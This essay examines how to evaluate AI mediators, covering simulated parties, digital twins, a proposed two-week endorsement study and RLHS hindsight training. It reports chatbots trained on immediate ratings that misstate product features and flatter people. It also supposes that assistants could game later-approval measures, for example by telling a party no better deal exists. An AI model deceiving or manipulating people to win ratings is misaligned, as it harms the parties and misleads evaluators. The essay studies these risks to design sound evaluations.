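This could make an assistant seem safer than it is. Suppose an assistant tells Ben that a partner who leaves a business always loses the right to its name. A simulated Ben might object because the underlying model has some legal knowledge. The real Ben, who has no lawyer, might believe the claim and sign. The researchers found that instructions limiting the simulator's knowledge made its reactions to being challenged more realistic but did not stop it from checking facts.

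### Predicting what one person would say

A more ambitious approach is to build a digital twin, a simulation of a particular person based on what they have already said about themselves. Early tests were encouraging. In one, twins matched people's answers 88% as well as those people matched their own answers when asked again.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and money. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects from privacy to jobs.

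| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Even random answers score 0.629, so every method looks good on this measure. The correlation is more useful because it measures whether the twins' answers are higher for people who gave higher answers themselves. At a correlation of 0.20, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

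An AI mediator that has interviewed Ben for ten minutes has much less information about his personality than these twins had, but much more about the bakery. The studies didn't cover settlements, so a model might do better with a detailed record of the dispute. But a fluent explanation of why Ben would approve a settlement isn't evidence that the model can distinguish him from someone who wouldn't.

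The twins did somewhat better on group averages, but their averages still differed from the human ones by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly as accurate as asking ten people. That could help a developer choose what to study next, but a survey of ten customers would be too small to certify a mediation service.

### When a ranking is enough

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two assistants is better can tolerate a lot of error, provided that it affects both equally. Suppose real parties would endorse 70% of assistant A's settlements and 60% of B's, and simulated parties endorse each assistant's settlements 20 percentage points more often. The evaluator would see 90% and 80%, and would still correctly rank A above B.

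Research on search engines gives some support for this use. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a model agreed with human assessors about which documents were relevant well enough to keep rankings valid. But the simulated searchers were unrealistic, writing 37.5 words per message compared with 12.8 for real people. Better prompts didn't fix this, and the evaluation remained biased until the researchers modified the model itself to behave more like real searchers.

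The ranking can be wrong if the simulation error favours one assistant. Suppose A asks hard questions and B flatters people, and real parties would endorse 70% of A's settlements and 60% of B's. If simulated parties overstate endorsement by 10 points for A and 25 for B, the evaluator sees 80% and 85% and picks B. This could realistically happen because simulators can misjudge how people react to being challenged. They can also hide differences between groups of people, according to research cited in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026). An assistant that serves older clients badly might therefore still rank first overall.

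Simulated parties are most useful when the researcher already knows the right answer, as with the fully specified opponents in TERMS-Bench. A developer could give a simulated Ana private instructions stating that the shop clears 2,500 a month, then see which assistants ask about it. But simulated people tend to volunteer information that real people withhold, so an assistant that finds the shortfall with a simulated Ana could still miss it with a real one. Outside judges can check whether the draft specifies what happens after a missed payment.

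A simulation can't supply a real person's later judgement. If a developer asks a simulated Ana how she feels about the deal after three months, her answer will depend on made-up details about how the shop did, whether Ben kept complaining and how much sleep she lost. An outside judge reading the original transcript doesn't know these things either. Researchers have to ask the real parties before they can report what share of them endorse an assistant's settlements.

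They can still use simulated answers to reduce the number of people they need. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that a few successful comparisons with people can't rule out systematic bias in a model's answers. Researchers can correct for the bias if they have some human answers to the same questions. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a design of this kind, which combines human observations with model predictions. In its simplest form,

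*estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (real answer − prediction) for the cases checked*

Suppose a model predicts that parties will endorse 85% of 1,000 settlements. Researchers then question the real parties in 100 of these, chosen at random. The model predicted 84% for those 100, but 64% of the parties endorsed their settlement. The prediction was 20 points too high, so the researchers subtract 20 points from 85% and estimate 65% for all 1,000.

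How much this saves depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real answers. With a correlation of *r*, an unlimited supply of predictions and the best possible weighting, *n* real answers are as informative as about *n* / (1 − *r*²) real answers without predictions. At the digital twins' correlation of 0.20, 100 real answers would be as informative as 104. If a model that had read the whole dispute reached 0.80, they would be as informative as 278, but researchers would need real parties' later answers to measure that correlation.

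## How an endorsement test could be run

Researchers could find out how often the standards disagree by applying all of them to the same real disputes. They have already used the parts of this proposed study separately, and each part has a known weakness.

The study compares two AI mediators. Assistant A looks for the terms with the highest Nash product on the parties' stated points. Assistant B also starts from those points but asks what they leave out, whether the parties can afford the terms, and what happens if the terms fail. The disputes are like Ana and Ben's, worth up to about $25,000, with some money due after signing. Cases with signs of violence go to a human mediator.

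1. Each party privately divides 100 points among the issues, on two different days, and estimates what having no deal would be worth.
2. A random draw assigns the dispute to A or B.
3. Researchers score the result on the parties' stated interests.
4. They record whether each party accepts the terms and how satisfied each is.
5. Two weeks later, an interviewer who works for neither developer shows each party the relevant facts and an alternative settlement.
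6. The interviewer asks whether the party would sign the same terms again, and which of the two settlements they would choose.
7. For a year, researchers check whether the parties carry out the terms and whether anyone goes to court.

A should score higher on points in either case. If points are a good guide to what people endorse, the parties should still prefer A's terms two weeks later. If points leave out too much, they should prefer the other assistant's terms by then. The study would show how often the choice of standard changes which assistant looks better, but not which standard matters more.

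### Before anyone signs

The method of dividing points comes from the jersey experiment, in which many sellers later gave different priorities. Asking the parties for their priorities twice before the mediation shows how much of this kind of change is noise.

The new test should make one change to Hale and Gratch's scoring and give each party their reservation value when a dispute goes unsettled. Hale and Gratch gave both sides zero if either walked away. Under that rule, an assistant that talked Ana into a 20-point deal would score higher than one that let her go to court, which she values at 35. Hale and Gratch also paid their human mediators a bonus only when the parties agreed, which gave the mediators a reason to push for a deal. Nobody's pay in the new test should depend on settlement.

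Project Deal is the precedent for random assignment, but agents running on different models traded with one another, so one person's model could affect another person's price. Anthropic found that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. Giving each dispute a single mediator avoids this problem.

### What cooling-off periods show

Some laws let people reconsider a settlement. When Welsh proposed a three-day delay for mediated settlements in 2001, Minnesota already gave debtors and creditors 72 hours to withdraw, and Florida gave couples ten days after family mediation if they had no lawyers with them. Anecdotal evidence suggests that very few people in Florida withdrew. Reilly (2023) supports Welsh's idea and suggests that parties could adopt a cooling-off period themselves where a court programme doesn't require one.

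Few withdrawals could mean that people are happy with their settlements, or that unhappy people don't use their right to withdraw. Cooling-off periods in consumer law raise the same problem. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a survey of businesses that had to let customers cancel. Of the sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told customers about the right orally. Sovern later said in Marketplace's *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that low use could mean that businesses offer better deals or that the right does no good.

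An Australian experiment suggests that silence is a poor sign of approval. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that customers with a cooling-off period didn't change their minds even when they thought the alternative was better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. The Consumer Action Law Centre (2016), which commissioned the research, said it challenged the assumption that people who don't cancel are satisfied. The interviewer should therefore ask Ben directly and never count a missing answer as a yes.

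Time alone may not change many answers either. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) describes an online experiment with 1,250 people. One player proposed how to split ten units of money or lottery tickets, and the other could accept, or reject and leave both with nothing. A day later, the second player got an unexpected chance to reconsider.

| Answer to an 8–2 split | Lottery tickets | Cash |
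|---|---|---|
| Accepted both times | 78 | 48 |
| Accepted, then rejected | 3 | 6 |
| Rejected, then accepted | 11 | 9 |
| Rejected both times | 20 | 31 |

Of the 135 people who first accepted the lopsided split, only nine (7%) rejected it the next day, while 20 (28%) of the 71 who first rejected it then accepted it. The fall in rejections was statistically significant only for lottery tickets, which offered a chance of winning €500. The delay mostly made people more willing to take a small share, which a critic concerned with just terms might not welcome.

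Oechssler and colleagues warn that people may have been reluctant to contradict their first answer, so the real effect of waiting could be larger. They also assumed that the about 7% who never returned had not changed their minds. But the players learned nothing new during the day and had no other split to consider, and a test of endorsement has to give the parties both new information and an alternative split.

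### The facts and the alternative

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is a precedent for supplying the facts. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them question experts and discuss the issues in small groups, then repeat the survey. Whoever writes the briefing papers can steer the answers, and it is hard to tell whether the reading, the experts or the discussion changed people's minds.

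In the proposed study, someone independent of both developers writes a page of facts for each party. Ben's page compares the instalments with the shop's earnings, describes what a court would probably order, and lists anything he raised in his interviews that the settlement leaves out. The interviewer asks Ben whether he would sign again, then gives him the page. He can challenge what is on it before the interviewer repeats the question. Asking twice helps separate the effect of the facts from that of two weeks' thought.

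The alternative settlement comes from the assistant that lost the draw. Both assistants interview the parties beforehand, in random order, and each drafts terms from its own interviews. If the losing assistant used the winner's interviews instead, it would benefit from questions it hadn't thought to ask. Ben sees both settlements in the same format and isn't told which assistant wrote each one, but he will recognise the one he signed, so the comparison is only partly blind.

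Ben's choice should also have consequences, so that he has a reason to answer carefully. If both partners prefer the alternative, they can switch to it, as in a post-settlement settlement. Otherwise they keep the original.

People tend to like what they have already chosen, and may feel bound by their own signature. Randomly assigning people to assistants can correct for this. Suppose 75% of the people who signed A's terms prefer them to B's, and 55% of those who signed B's terms prefer them to A's. The share preferring A's terms is then 75% in the first group and 45% in the second, which averages 60%. If loyalty adds the same amount in both groups (here 15 points), it cancels out in the average and a real preference for A's terms remains. It won't cancel out if one assistant gains extra loyalty through flattery, so researchers should also check the transcripts for that.

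### Would you sign it again?

Medical researchers have long asked patients a similar question. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* calls the Decision Regret Scale, which dates from 2003, the most widely used measure of regret about healthcare decisions. Patients respond to five statements, including one that the decision was right and another that they would make the same choice again. The answers give a score from 0 (no regret) to 100.

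Most regret scores are low, which makes it hard to tell a good decision from a tolerable one. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, the average was 11.7 and 43% of patients reported no regret. Scores also depend heavily on whom researchers ask and which decision they ask about. In *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey of 1,373 people about their most difficult decision, the average was 28.8 and 84% had some regret. An assistant's regret score therefore means little without another assistant's score on similar disputes for comparison.

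The statement about making the same choice again may be the most useful of the five. Among 136 patients in *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, it drew the most regret, averaging about 15 points compared with 10 for the whole scale. But at least half the patients expressed no regret on it. Offering Ben a specific alternative should reveal more, because he can be content with his settlement and still see that another is better.

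Regret also reflects how life is going. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* found that patients with more regret tended to have poorer physical and mental health. If Ana's shop floods in the tenth month, she may regret a sensible settlement. She may also believe she expected trouble all along, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

For this reason, the interviewer asks the main question after two weeks, when little has happened and the page of facts contains only what someone could have found out at signing. At signing, each party writes down how likely they think a missed payment is. A year later, the interviewer asks whether they would sign again knowing what they know now, and whether signing was sensible given what they knew then. The interviewer can check Ana's memory against her written forecast. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility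 Decision Making* supports separating these questions, since it distinguishes regret at having decided badly from regret at learning that another choice would have turned out better. It also recommends distinguishing immediate from delayed regret.

### When one partner disagrees or disappears

A settlement needs both parties' consent, so averaging their answers can be misleading. If 80% of people endorse their settlements, the share of settlements that both parties endorse could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how often both people in a dispute are dissatisfied. Researchers should report how often both parties endorse the terms, how often only one does, and how often neither does.

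Evaluators should also report the results by role. If landlords endorse 95% of an assistant's settlements and tenants endorse 50%, the average of 72.5% may seem respectable even though half the tenants would not sign again.

People who drop out are a bigger problem, because those who regret a settlement may not want to talk about it. In Project Deal, where the participants were colleagues of the people running the survey, 61 of the 69 employees started it and 52 finished. The Maryland researchers lost touch with more than half of their small-claims participants within months.

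Suppose researchers ask 200 people who reached settlements with an assistant's help whether they would sign again. Of the 120 who answer, 84 say yes. That is a rate of 70%, but the rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the 80 who didn't answer would sign again, to 82%, if all of them would. They can narrow this range by choosing 20 of the 80 at random and trying much harder to reach them. If the researchers reach all 20 and ten would sign again, the best estimate is that 40 of the 80 would, which makes the overall rate (84 + 40) / 200, or 62%.

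The results should also include disputes that end without a deal, as they do when evaluators measure durability. Because these parties have no signed terms to endorse, the interviewer asks each one whether they still think leaving was right and whether they would have accepted the alternative. The main result for each assistant is the share of all disputes it received that ended in a settlement both parties endorse. Researchers should report good decisions to walk away beside that figure, so that readers don't mistake them for failures.

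### How many disputes the study needs

Project Deal's sample was too small to show whether its 17 to 11 split in favour of the stronger agent reflected a real preference. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 34% of the time. Even if 60% of people preferred the stronger agent, a sample of 28 would have only about a 15% chance of producing a significant result.

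Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. These requirements correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 from the normal distribution. The number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split is

*n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194*

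A smaller preference of 55% would take 783 comparisons, while 47 would be enough for a preference of 70%.

Ana's and Ben's answers are not independent because they are about the same terms. The simplest solution is to use one randomly chosen partner from each dispute for this calculation. If 60% of disputes settle and 75% of the chosen partners answer, the study needs 194 / (0.6 × 0.75), or about 432 disputes.

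Comparing the assistants' overall endorsement rates takes more disputes than the choice between two settlements. If both parties endorse the settlement in 60% of one assistant's disputes and 50% of the other's, the study would need about 388 disputes for each assistant, or 776 in all, to detect the difference, even if everyone answered. But the choice between two settlements covers only disputes that settled, and the two assistants may settle different kinds of dispute. A study with enough money should be large enough for both comparisons.

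### What the results would mean

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| High stated score, low later endorsement | The points left something out, or priorities changed | Ask for points again and ask what is missing |
| High satisfaction at signing, low later endorsement | Flattery, pressure or missing facts | Compare the answers before and after the page of facts |
| Low stated score, high later endorsement | The terms serve an interest that wasn't on the list, or the party is loyal to their signature | See whether the party also prefers the terms to the alternative |
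| High endorsement, broken terms | Bad luck, unaffordable terms or a partner who chose not to pay | Compare the payments with the accounts available at signing |
| Low endorsement, terms kept | Going to court costs too much, or the party is afraid | Ask privately why they comply |
| High on every measure | The standards agree about this settlement | Check the effects on outsiders and the likely court award |

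One settlement can fit a pattern by chance, so researchers should check how often each pattern occurs with each assistant. If high scores usually go with later endorsement, a company could rely on points for routine disputes and interview the parties in only a sample of them. If assistant A regularly scores higher but people later choose the other assistant's terms, a company that relied on points would still pick A.

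The yearly follow-up can also test the endorsement measure. If people who say at two weeks that they would sign again are no more likely than others to keep the terms, their answers may still matter for their own sake, but evaluators shouldn't use them to predict whether a settlement will last.

### Cost and confidentiality

Suppose the researchers pay Adri's base price of $299 for each dispute and give each party $50 for each of two interviews. For 432 disputes, that comes to about $216,000, not counting staff, the independent fact pages or the second assistant's interviews. That is far more than a satisfaction survey costs, but a court system or a large mediation company could afford it.

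The delay may be harder to accept, because developers will probably have replaced both models before the year is over. If the two-week results predict compliance well in the first study, later studies can use them to compare new models, with an occasional check of compliance after a year.

The study also needs information that mediation normally keeps private. Ana should decide before the mediation starts whether the fact page can include her accounts. If she refuses, researchers should record that Ben answered without them. The alternative settlement could also reveal private information. If it offers Ben more than Ana ever proposed, he may conclude that she told the other assistant she could pay more. Each assistant should build its draft only from information the parties have agreed to share.

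Welsh preferred a cooling-off period partly because it protects confidentiality. If parties had to prove that a mediator pressured them, the mediator might have to testify about a private session, whereas a party can withdraw during a cooling-off period without explaining why. Researchers can likewise record Ben's answer about whether he would sign again without publishing the conversation.

The two-week interview might itself damage a settlement, though. A couple who had stopped arguing about the bakery might start again after reading about better terms. The researchers should leave a randomly chosen group of disputes out of the interview and check only whether those parties keep their settlements. If those settlements last longer than the others, the interview is doing damage.

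### Training on later approval

If the study works, developers will want to train assistants on its results. Many already train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. People usually give these ratings straight after the conversation, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out. The assistant can raise its rating by making that guess more optimistic.

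In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated customer takes a chatbot's advice, another model simulates what happens next, and the customer rates the chatbot only after seeing the result. The simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's description of the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

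The main test was an online shop where the chatbot could see each product's features but the customer could not. Language models played the customers during training. As training on immediate ratings went on, the customers' satisfaction rose but the real value of their purchases fell. One chatbot said that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the trained chatbots. Participants rated the service once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. True utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

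| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a survey at the end of the conversation would not have shown the difference. The result is the best direct evidence that asking people later can improve an assistant as well as measure it. The models were small and are now old, but the incentive to please people before they know the outcome doesn't depend on a model's size.

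A settlement is harder to simulate than a purchase. The researchers had assigned the shoppers a requirement, and a single fact showed whether the product met it. A developer could simulate Ana's payments by running the shop's accounts through many possible years and showing both partners how often she falls behind, but no such calculation would show how Ben will feel about the missing acknowledgement. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so someone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would not have found out. The same could happen to a party an assistant talks out of a good settlement.

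An assistant trained on the two-week interview could also learn to influence the answer. It might tell Ben throughout the mediation that no better deal exists, so that he dismisses the alternative when he sees it. It might favour terms that look good on a one-page summary but have details that cause trouble. Preventing the developer from controlling the fact page and the alternative removes the easiest opportunities for influence, but the assistant still talks to Ben for much longer than the interviewer does.

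Evaluators therefore need some measures that developers can't train on, such as the yearly payment records and a lawyer's view of whether the terms are just. Suppose training raises two-week endorsement from 60% to 75% on similar disputes, but the share of parties who keep to the terms doesn't change and the lawyers like the terms less. The assistant has then probably learned to win endorsement without improving its settlements. A court or an independent institute would have to hold the records, because a developer that can see them can train on them.
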